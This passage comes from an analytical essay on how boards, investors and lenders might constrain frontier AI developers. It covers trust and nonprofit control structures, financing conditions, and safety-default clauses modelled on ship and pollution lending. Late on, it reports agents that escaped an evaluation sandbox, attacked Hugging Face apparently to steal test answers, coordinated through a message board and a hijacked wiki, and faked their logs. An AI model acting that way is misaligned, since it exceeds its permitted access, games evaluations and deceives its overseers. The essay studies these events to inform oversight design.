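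Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If that is the committee whose consent the trust needs, Amodei, a founder, has a say over the director who gives the trust its majority.

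Shareholders may also be able to change the trust or abolish it. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. It called these provisions a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

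The charter in force before the listing allowed the trust's shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. From this, loops concluded that any way to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October 2026.

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters with Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. This makes it hard for a hostile investor to remove the trust by buying shares. But the trust can restrain the founders only if enough employees support it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all its staff sided with him.

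The founders' control could also end. According to Libnanews, this process begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, about 18 months in total, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor that bought a large stake would have to win elections over several years, and the trust would still choose the other directors.

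If the trust's shares disappeared as well, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions, which require them to consider people outside the company. But the independent body that could replace them for neglecting that duty would be gone.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

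In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose shares have no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time, so even an investor that bought most of the shares would not control the board.

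OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring, because state law protects charitable assets. To secure this, it made commitments to them about governance and safety. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, because it excludes shareholders' financial interests from those decisions.

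The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receive its safety information. A financier would want this access after a safety failure, but Kolter has it at all times.

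The main weakness in the OpenAI Foundation's oversight of OpenAI Group is that their boards overlap. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also served on OpenAI Group's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not be on OpenAI Group's board. Those two can question decisions, but the other directors can still outvote them.

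Investors didn't negotiate the safety undertakings and can't rely on them as they could on a loan covenant. If OpenAI broke them, the attorneys general would have to find out and then act, and they answer to voters rather than to people with money at risk in the company.

### Microsoft's influence without a board seat

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by November 2023, yet it learned only minutes before the public that the board was dismissing Altman. After he returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a board observer, who could attend meetings and read board papers but not vote. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI decided to update its main partners and investors in regular meetings instead.

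Microsoft's commercial contracts have given it more power than its board observer did. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which let Microsoft bargain over the new terms. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Some other terms depended on whether an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, a major financier, was therefore willing to make contract rights depend on a technical judgment about an AI system. However, the panel was to judge what OpenAI's technology could do, and a very capable system may not have caused any harm.

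### Money that depended on restructuring

The clearest triggers in OpenAI's financing concerned its corporate structure. In October 2024 investors led by Thrive Capital put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The New York Times, which had seen documents from the deal, reported that the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. Reuters reported that investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is uncertain exactly what investors could have demanded.

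The investors expected shares but would have become creditors if OpenAI missed the deadline, the reverse of a convertible note. OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and a loss of around $5 billion, so it would have struggled to repay the $6.6 billion without raising more from new investors, who would have known the money was needed to repay earlier ones.

SoftBank set a shorter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors. Its announcement set out how the payments would depend on the restructuring:

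| Payment | OpenAI restructures by the end of 2025 | OpenAI misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First, from April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second, in December 2025 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion |

SoftBank could have carried out its threat by keeping its second payment small. That would have been easier than recovering money OpenAI might already have spent, as the 2024 investors would have had to do. An investor that wanted to use money to influence safety would have the same advantage if it paid in stages.

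Both conditions favored looser nonprofit control, and neither is known to have mentioned safety. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in return for a large shareholding. Former employees and others objected, and the two attorneys general scrutinized the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final structure preserved the nonprofit's power over the board but removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline with about two months to spare, and SoftBank finished paying in December 2025.

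The deadlines were probably not the main cause of the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to remove the caps anyway, because they made it harder to raise money. But a long negotiation with the attorneys general could have made it miss SoftBank's deadline, which would have cost it $20 billion. The officials still secured the safety undertakings, perhaps partly because OpenAI was in a hurry.

Amazon later staged its payments in a similar way. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI $50 billion but held back $35 billion until OpenAI met certain conditions, which according to press reports could include listing on a stock exchange or achieving artificial general intelligence. Safety problems can indirectly delay a payment that depends on a listing, since Altman postponed OpenAI's listing because of the Hugging Face attack. But such a condition also gives the company a reason to list as soon as it can, even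 if its safety problems remain unsolved.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

Control of xAI passed to SpaceX's shareholders when the companies merged, and Musk holds most of the shareholder votes. He owns nearly all of a class of SpaceX shares that carry ten votes each, while public investors bought shares with one vote each. According to press accounts of the prospectus, he had about 85% of the voting power before the June 2026 listing. The sale reduced that percentage only slightly, because the new shares made up a small part of the company.

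Ten-vote shares let their owner keep control with a small stake. If a company has 100 shares and one person owns 10 that carry ten votes each, that person has 100 votes, while the other 90 shares, with one vote each, have 90. So Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose the directors. Under the prospectus, reportedly, only holders of ten-vote shares can also remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice he can't be removed without his own vote.

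The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Anthropic, where several founders share control. At least four of the founders must normally agree before they can cast the Class F votes, and the trust elects most of the directors. SpaceX has no comparable trust or nonprofit and is not a public benefit corporation. xAI had been one under Nevada law but gave up that status in 2024.

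Shareholders may also find it difficult to sue. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that investors must hold before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would cost tens of billions of dollars.

A financier who wanted to influence xAI's safety practices would therefore have to bargain with Musk before providing the money, as SpaceX's chip lenders did over launching their collateral into space. Existing SpaceX shareholders can sell their shares or object publicly, but they can't outvote him.

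### What cloud partners can learn and influence

Cloud companies have also obtained rights that fall short of a board seat. In January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, after using the agency's legal powers to collect documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

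The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant rights to equity and revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Some cloud companies also had the right to be consulted on certain decisions, or had some control or exclusivity. The partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get.

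A right to be consulted can reveal a problem to a partner while there is still time to object, though it doesn't let the partner block the decision. Suppose Fernhill had to consult its cloud provider before releasing a major model. The provider could ask for the safety tests, and Fernhill would find it awkward to refuse a company that supplied its computing power.

The staff were studying competition and worried about how partners might use this access. A cloud company could learn from a developer's plans while building a competing model, or make it costly for the developer to switch providers. Both risks would make a developer less willing to share safety information. A developer might more readily accept an independent expert who could report only certain findings to the cloud company.

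### Rights triggered by a safety failure

No known public document gives a financier of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX a right triggered by a safety failure. The nearest equivalents belong to bodies that did not finance the companies. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can stop a release, and Anthropic's trustees receive notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model.

The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and SpaceX, which are listed. Securities law requires them to tell investors about material risks, so a clause that made billions of dollars payable after an AI accident should have appeared in their prospectuses. OpenAI is private and has published little about its investors' rights. Even at Anthropic, some agreements with early investors were still private in October 2026, and an unusual covenant in its bank credit agreement could also have gone unnoticed.

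A safety failure could still trigger an ordinary default clause. Many loan agreements treat a large court judgment as an event of default if the borrower neither pays it nor obtains a delay within a set time, often 60 days. If one of Fernhill's models caused an accident and a court ordered the company to pay $300 million, its bank could demand repayment of the loan if Fernhill did neither in time. But the lawsuit might take years, and by then Fernhill could have replaced the model several times.

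## Loans that already treat safety or environmental failures as defaults

A court judgment against Fernhill could take years to put its bank loan into default. Ship lenders rarely have to wait that long, because they can often declare a default when an inspector suspends a certificate, even if the ship has never had an accident. Lenders to airlines, power plants and factories use similar clauses, and economists have measured how some of these clauses affect pollution. Sustainability-linked loans are better known, but a borrower that misses its targets usually only pays slightly more interest. Most studies find that these loans change little.

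### Ships and their certificates

Classification societies are private organizations that write technical rules for ships, survey hulls and machinery, and certify the ships that comply. A bank can't inspect a ship on the other side of the world every few months, so it relies on a society's surveyors. BIMCO's *SHIPTERM* (2017), a standard term sheet for ship loans, has a box for the society's name and the "class notation", a code that records what the society has certified.

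Lenders make a ship's classification certificate a condition of the loan. A loan agreement for the Greek shipowner Euroseas, CapEdge's *Exhibit 4.27*, requires each ship to hold "the highest class available for a vessel of her type". The classification society must belong to the International Association of Classification Societies and have the lender's written approval. Shipowners pay the societies that inspect their ships, so without this restriction an owner facing expensive repairs might switch to a more lenient one.

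Certificates also cover how a company runs its ships. Under the International Safety Management Code, an operator needs a Document of Compliance and each ship needs a Safety Management Certificate. The ship's country of registration, or an organization acting for it, audits the operator and can withdraw either document. Law Insider's *Compliance with ISM Code and ISPS Code* reproduces a clause from loans to another Greek owner, Seanergy, that appears to be an event of default. It applies if a borrower or the ship's manager "fails or omits to comply" with the safety code or a related security code, or lacks the required documents. The clause includes no cure period, though the rest of the agreement may supply one.

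Suppose a bank has lent $30 million against a tanker. A surveyor from the ship's classification society finds corroded steel in a ballast tank and gives the owner three months to replace it. If the owner does nothing, the society can suspend the ship's class. Hull insurance often ends automatically when class is suspended, and few customers will charter an uninsured ship. The society's notice of suspension is enough to show a default, so the bank doesn't have to prove that the steel was dangerous.

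An event of default can be something other than a breach of contract, as Timagenis (2018) points out in writing about how creditors enforce ship loans. The law firm Seward & Kissel lists common examples, such as the cancellation of a charter, or a ship's arrest (detention by a court) for longer than an agreed period. A lender to an AI developer could likewise treat an outside body's decision as an event of default, to avoid arguing over whether the developer had been careless.

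But inspectors can be wrong. The tanker *Erika* was still certified by the Italian classification society RINA when it broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and caused a huge oil spill. A lender that relied on the certificate alone would have had no warning. French courts later held RINA partly responsible.

### Losing a licence to operate

An airline needs an air operator certificate from its national regulator, and aircraft leases commonly make the loss of that certificate an event of default. The lessor wants its aircraft back before the grounded airline runs out of money to maintain them.

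Regulators can also ground a type of aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines that flew it kept their certificates, and those that leased it generally still owed rent. Similarly, a government order to withdraw one AI model would harm a lender much less than an order that stopped the developer from operating, and a default clause would have to specify which kind of order it covers.

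Nuclear plants depend even more heavily on a regulator's permission. In 2014 the US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Georgia Power for two reactors at its Vogtle plant. In certain circumstances, losing necessary regulatory approvals would have required the company to repay the loans over five years. A borrower is more likely to survive repayment over five years than a demand for the whole debt at once, so a lender may be more willing to require it.

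### The Equator Principles

Many large banks follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework launched in 2003, when they finance projects such as mines, dams and pipelines. The bank first grades the project by its likely environmental and social harm. For a high-risk project, the borrower must assess the harm and write a plan to manage it. If the plan falls short of the required standards, the borrower and the bank agree on a list of corrections.

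The loan agreement then includes covenants to follow the plan and report on progress, and an independent consultant checks the reports. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the bank first works with it to fix the problem. If the borrower still does not comply by the end of an agreed grace period, the bank may use its remedies, including calling an event of default.

The bank doesn't have to use them, and the Principles give people near the project no right to force it to. It can also sell its share of the loan, as the Dutch bank ING did in 2017 after protests led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The pipeline opened a few months later.

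The Principles seem to have affected lending. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Amiram and colleagues, which found that banks that adopted the Principles used more environmental covenants and charged committed borrowers less. A loan for an AI data centre could fall under the Principles, but the plan would cover the building's water use, noise and diesel generators, not the models running inside.

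### Pollution covenants in company loans

Ordinary corporate loans also contain promises about pollution. According to the accounting researcher Arthur Morris, US loan contracts all include a general promise to obey environmental law, and breaking an environmental covenant is commonly an event of default by itself. Some covenants also require the borrower to clean up pollution. One that Morris quotes applies as soon as a lender has "a reasonable belief" that material violations may exist, so the lender does not have to wait for a regulator to confirm them.

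Stacey Choy, Shushu Jiang, Scott Liao and Emma Wang looked for covenants that go beyond obeying the law. They counted promises to disclose environmental problems, to prevent or repair damage, and to hire an environmental auditor. Jiang reports that 42% of the loans in their sample had at least one such covenant, in these combinations:

| Covenants in the loan | Share of loans with an environmental covenant |
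|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 51% |
| Action only | 8% |
| Audit only | None |
| Disclosure with either action or an audit | 29% |
| All three | 13% |

The researchers measured public enforcement by the average number of inspections and enforcement actions per factory in each state and year. After taking out a loan, borrowers with environmental covenants cut their toxic releases more where enforcement was strict than where it was lax. In strict states, the cuts were larger when the loan combined disclosure with an audit or a duty to act. The researchers found no evidence that financial covenants had the same effect.

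The researchers argue that regulators help lenders in two ways. Fines make pollution a threat to repayment, and lenders can use published violations to decide when to demand an audit or repairs. The companies in the study may differ in other ways, but the researchers found that those with covenants in strict states were more likely to modify their products to reduce pollution.

Researchers disagree about whether lenders ask for more environmental covenants where regulatory enforcement is stronger or where it is weaker. Morris contrasts the Choy team's findings with a 2025 study by Demerjian and colleagues, which measured enforcement differently and found that lenders used covenants as a substitute for it. The dispute is about how often lenders use covenants, which could be common in a state with lax enforcement and still have less effect there.

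### When the lender may have to pay for the clean-up

The US Superfund law of 1980 gives some lenders a more direct reason to care about pollution. It makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site liable for cleaning it up, even if they obeyed every rule in force at the time. A single owner or operator can owe the entire cost, which averaged $25 million to $30 million in 1995. The law exempts a lender that has a claim on the property only to secure its loan, as long as it doesn't participate in managing the site.

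Courts disagreed about what counted as participation. In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that lenders were not liable if they stayed out of day-to-day operations. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a company's finances to be able to influence how the company treated hazardous waste. Ordinary covenants and inspections could give a lender that ability, so banks risked liability by trying to prevent pollution.

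Congress rejected this test in the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996. Under the Act, "merely having the capacity to influence" a site is not participation in management. A lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance and assumes responsibility for hazardous waste, or if it controls the site as a manager would. It does not become liable just by requiring environmental covenants, inspecting the site, advising the borrower, renegotiating the loan or using its remedies after a default.

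*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) used the 1996 Act to estimate how much lenders' fear of liability had been restraining polluters. Because the Act reduced lenders' liability most in the three states that *Fleet Factors* covered, Bellon compared factories there with factories elsewhere, before and after the Act.

| Outcome in the three states, relative to elsewhere | Change after 1996 |
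|---|---|
| Pollution on the factory site | +13.7% |
| Likelihood of at least one environmental violation | +17.54% |
| Changes to production processes that reduce pollution | −36.64% |
| Employment | +2.08% |
| Production | No significant change |

Smokestack emissions, which the Superfund rules did not cover, did not change significantly, so a general decline in environmental standards in those states is a less likely explanation. Pollution rose most at companies with a lot of debt or close to bankruptcy, where lenders would have had the most bargaining power.

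Rohan Pitchford's 1995 economic theory had predicted the opposite. Suppose a factory owes its lender $60 million. It earns $100 million if it avoids an accident, which leaves it $40 million after repaying the loan, and goes bankrupt if it has one. A lender that might have to pay for a clean-up may demand $75 million instead, leaving the factory only $25 million to gain from being careful. Bellon's results suggest that the lender's extra monitoring mattered more than this effect. But they come from a draft paper about only three states, and something else may have changed there, although Bellon found no unusual change after 1996 in 12 measures of those states' economies, taxes and public finances.

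The 1996 Act made it safer for lenders to monitor borrowers for pollution, but it also removed much of their reason to do so. No comparable American law makes lenders to AI developers liable for harm that the developers' models cause, or gives them a safe harbour. If Congress created such a liability, it would also need to state clearly that a lender may ask for a safety test without becoming responsible for the model.

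### Financial pressure and dangerous workplaces

A lender that steps in only to protect its money can make a company less safe. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) covers 2,049 non-financial US companies with covenants on net worth or the current ratio between 2000 and 2017. It uses Chava and Roberts's method of comparing companies on either side of a covenant limit.

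Workplace health and safety violations rose by 22% in the year after a breach, and by 25% among companies within 20% of the limit. The three economists also report an 83% rise in penalties, although the average company's penalties came to only $5,591 a year. They suggest that companies under pressure from lenders spent less on safety and cut staff, leaving the remaining workers overstretched. Among companies near the limit, those with the highest union membership showed no significant increase in violations.

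A rise in recorded violations could partly reflect where inspectors chose to go, but separate survey data also showed more injuries and illnesses in hazardous industries after breaches. The paper is a working draft, but it suggests that charging an AI developer fees and cutting its credit after an accident could make it less safe.

### Sustainability-linked loans

A sustainability-linked loan can fund any purpose, but its interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets social or environmental targets. Du and colleagues give the example of the Italian utility Enel, which aimed to emit less than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by 2023. Enel missed the target, which raised the interest on some of its bonds by 0.25 percentage points but did not let bondholders demand early repayment.

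Norton Rose Fulbright's *Responsible Capital* finds that such adjustments on loans are typically only a few basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings whose rate moved by 2.5 basis points for each step in an outside agency's sustainability rating. By comparison, a one-step credit downgrade would have cost the computer maker HP 12.5 basis points on a 2020 credit line. Riskier European borrowers typically faced total adjustments of 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction in 2022, according to Reorg (2023). The law firm CMS found larger penalties, of 10 to 50 basis points, in most of the sustainability-linked bonds it examined.

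On a fully drawn $15 billion loan, the size of Anthropic's credit line, these changes would cost:

| Change in interest rate | Example | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 basis points | One step in Crown's sustainability rating | $3.75 million |
| 7.5 to 10 basis points | Riskier European borrowers, 2022 | $11.25 million to $15 million |
| 12.5 basis points | One-step credit downgrade at HP | $18.75 million |
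| 10 to 50 basis points | Most sustainability-linked bonds in the CMS sample | $15 million to $75 million |

The interest Anthropic earns on its cash would cover a $15 million penalty in less than three days.

Missing a target in a sustainability-linked loan seldom leads to a default. The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability-linked loans*, a set of model clauses, explains that the threat of default might discourage borrowers from agreeing to ambitious targets. It suggests a higher interest rate instead, or "declassification", after which nobody may describe the loan as sustainability-linked. LexisNexis notes that even breaking a sustainability promise, such as the duty to report, typically counts only as a missed target. The Loan Market Association updated its model terms in August 2026 but kept their core structure, according to Pinsent Masons (2026).

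Most research finds that these loans have little effect on borrowers. Kim and colleagues studied 1,831 of them from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. Borrowers already had good scores for environmental, social and governance performance, and the scores did not improve after they took out the loans. For 37% of the loans, the researchers could find no public details of the targets or their link to the interest rate, and those borrowers' scores got worse. Borrowers also paid up to 18 basis points more than for similar conventional loans, mostly in fees. Some may therefore have paid more for the label than they could have lost by missing a target.

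Du and colleagues found that banks gave the loans to companies that were already less likely to default, which explained most of their lower default rate. The market has shrunk since 2021 as suspicion of empty environmental claims has grown. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (2023), found no significant improvement after loans made between 2017 and 2022. A study of European borrowers by Dursun-de Neef and colleagues found better scores, but these scores are agencies' opinions and can rise even when pollution doesn't fall.

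Emissions are a more direct test. In *Do sustainable loans deliver?*, de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella (2026) followed borrowers for up to three years and found no significant effect on emissions across 196 sustainability-linked loans. They found large reductions after green loans, which can fund only environmental projects. However, the sample included just 30 green loans, and companies that choose them may already be planning to cut emissions.

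The penalties were tiny and borrowers helped choose their own targets, so these results don't show that borrowers ignore financial penalties. A safety covenant with a similarly small interest adjustment would probably have just as little effect on an AI developer.

### What an AI lender would lack

A ship lender can rely on a certificate that an outside specialist issues under published rules. Outside evaluators already test some frontier AI models, but a developer doesn't need their approval to sell a model or insure its business, and the evaluators share no rules that set a pass mark in advance. A lender could write one evaluator's test into a contract, but failing it would have only the consequences set out there.

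Some AI failures would be about as easy to verify as the loss of a certificate. A developer either has or hasn't received a government order to withdraw a model, and investigators can often establish whether its systems broke into another company's computers. It is much harder to measure whether a model is likely to deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, and those dangers may matter more.

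The biggest difference is who bears the loss. A ship that loses its class soon stops earning the money to repay its loan, while an unsafe AI model can remain profitable even as it harms other people. A safety failure can hurt financiers too, as OpenAI's postponed listing showed, but the next one may not. Pollution could likewise harm others without hurting the polluter's lenders, until fines and clean-up bills made it a credit risk. Without comparable laws for AI, a bank would have less reason to ask for a safety covenant and fewer inspection reports to help it spot a breach.

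## What would count as a safety default

A lender to an AI developer has no equivalent of a ship's certificate to rely on, so the financing agreement would have to specify which events count as a safety default. Suppose Fernhill's bank proposed a short clause that made it an event of default for Fernhill to release an unsafe model.

That clause would be nearly useless, because nobody can observe that a model is unsafe as directly as they can observe a missed payment. If Fernhill's staff made that judgment, the bank couldn't check it. Fernhill could also call a release a "research preview" and deny that it had released anything. A serious accident might settle the dispute, but only after the harm was done. And because an engineer's memo saying a model was unsafe could make the company lose its loan, engineers would stop writing such memos.

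A usable trigger must be an event that an outsider can verify and that the developer cannot escape by rewording a document. It must come early enough for the financier's response to matter, and it must not leave an honest developer worse off than a secretive one. These requirements conflict because the earliest signs of danger usually appear inside the company, where they are easy to hide and hard to verify.

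In the sample clauses below, the Safety Examiner is an independent expert whom Fernhill and its lenders name in the agreement, and the Majority Lenders are those holding more than half of the loan.

### Breaking the developer's own safety framework

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each capability level requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both. xAI's relied more than most on numerical benchmarks, which would suit a lender, but had no condition for halting development.

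A lender could make the developer promise to follow its own safety framework. The developer could hardly call its own policy unreasonable, and in some places the law already requires compliance. California's *SB 53* (2025), for example, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

But the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many important commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A low score doesn't prove that a company behaves carelessly, since the study scored only what the company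 had written down. But a court enforcing a covenant would also start from the written policy.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it believed it had complied and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework, according to Fortune (2026). If a bank had declared a default over the release, it could have ended up in court over the meaning of wording that OpenAI wrote.

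Developers can also change their frameworks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture fund Variant, quotes OpenAI as saying it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and concludes that a policy the company can rewrite is not a veto.

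Suppose Fernhill commits in its January safety framework not to train a model above a certain capability level without strict protection against theft. In June, Fernhill finds the protection too expensive and deletes the commitment. In July, it trains the model. If the loan agreement requires Fernhill to follow "its safety framework", Fernhill never breaches the agreement. If the January version is attached to the agreement, Fernhill breaches it in July. If weakening the framework also requires consent, the default occurs in June, before training starts.

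A fixed version can become outdated, though. A test that is demanding when a five-year loan begins may be trivial two years later, and some changes that look like weakening simply replace a bad test with a better one. The contract should therefore let the developer strengthen its framework freely, and give someone with technical knowledge the power to approve other changes:

> The Borrower must follow the safety framework attached to this agreement. It may add or strengthen a safeguard at any time. It may remove or weaken one only if the Safety Examiner certifies that the change does not increase the risk of serious harm, or if the Majority Lenders consent. A breach becomes an event of default if the Borrower does not correct it within 30 days.

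This clause can take effect early and is hard to avoid by rewording. Compliance is still difficult to verify, because the lender can read a new framework on the company's website but can't see whether staff follow it.

### A serious incident

An accident is easier to verify than a broken internal rule, and several laws already define what counts as an accident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and an Illinois law copy California's definition of that term. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White.

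The definition failed its first major test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared these events with the four kinds of incident in the state laws:

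| Kind of incident | What the definition also requires | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The behavior shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer was not testing for it | Unclear |

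Arnold and Llerena wrote soon after the attack, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. It would still be hard to prove that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California official told a hearing on 10 August, before METR published its findings, that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta.

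A financing agreement that used the state definition would therefore probably not have covered the best-known AI safety failure of the year. The RAISE Act also excludes losses in share value from the damage it counts. If an accident cut a developer's market value by $100 billion, none of that would count toward the $1 billion threshold, although it is the loss shareholders would feel most.

Europe's wording is broader and fits the Hugging Face attack much better. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. But under the code, the Act's definitions take precedence. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system"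 that leads to certain harms. Those harms include death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, but the Act does not list cyberattacks by name. A developer could argue that a break-in that damaged nothing falls outside the definition.

OpenAI has filed at least one EU incident report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident happened in the spring, and the European Commission would not say when it received the report.

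Statutory definitions also change. OpenAI has publicly asked for changes to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. A contract that refers to the law "as amended" would change with it, whether or not that suited the lender. Writing out the facts that matter is safer:

> A default occurs if an AI system that the Borrower is developing, testing or operating gets past a security control and enters a third party's computer system without permission, or causes death, serious injury or more than $10 million of damage. The default becomes an event of default if the Borrower does not tell the Lender within five days of discovering it, or does not complete the Safety Examiner's required corrections within 90 days.

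The clause covers unreleased models and requires no proof that a model intended to deceive anyone. It refers to security controls because agents visit huge numbers of websites, and some owners would say they had never given permission. Fernhill would probably also ask to exclude attacks by customers who misuse its models. The bank might agree if another clause covered Fernhill's safeguards against misuse.

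Fernhill can cure a default even after an accident, because the clause defines the cure as prompt disclosure followed by corrections. The European rules have a similar aim. The Commission's position is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts this will hold in practice.

A default triggered by a serious incident still comes late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping test environments. A lender might want such near misses to count as defaults too. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This definition covers many ordinary events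 at a company that tests dangerous models, and the company decides which of them to record. If every recorded near miss could endanger a loan, the company would soon record very few. Near misses are therefore better suited to a duty to report than to a default.

### A dangerous capability without the required safeguards

A trigger based on what a model can do could take effect before any accident. OpenAI's framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which presents an unprecedented kind of threat, also needs them during development.

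A developer should be in default if its model reaches a capability threshold and it uses the model without the required safeguards. Reaching the threshold should not be enough, because that would give the developer a reason to say that its model fell just short. For example, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. If that announcement had made a loan of billions of dollars fall due, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to rate the model lower.

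Even OpenAI's definition of Critical is open to dispute. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models involved had met it, and OpenAI did not answer that question. One part of the definition requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. To avoid such disputes, a lender would need a default clause that names a specific test and a pass mark.

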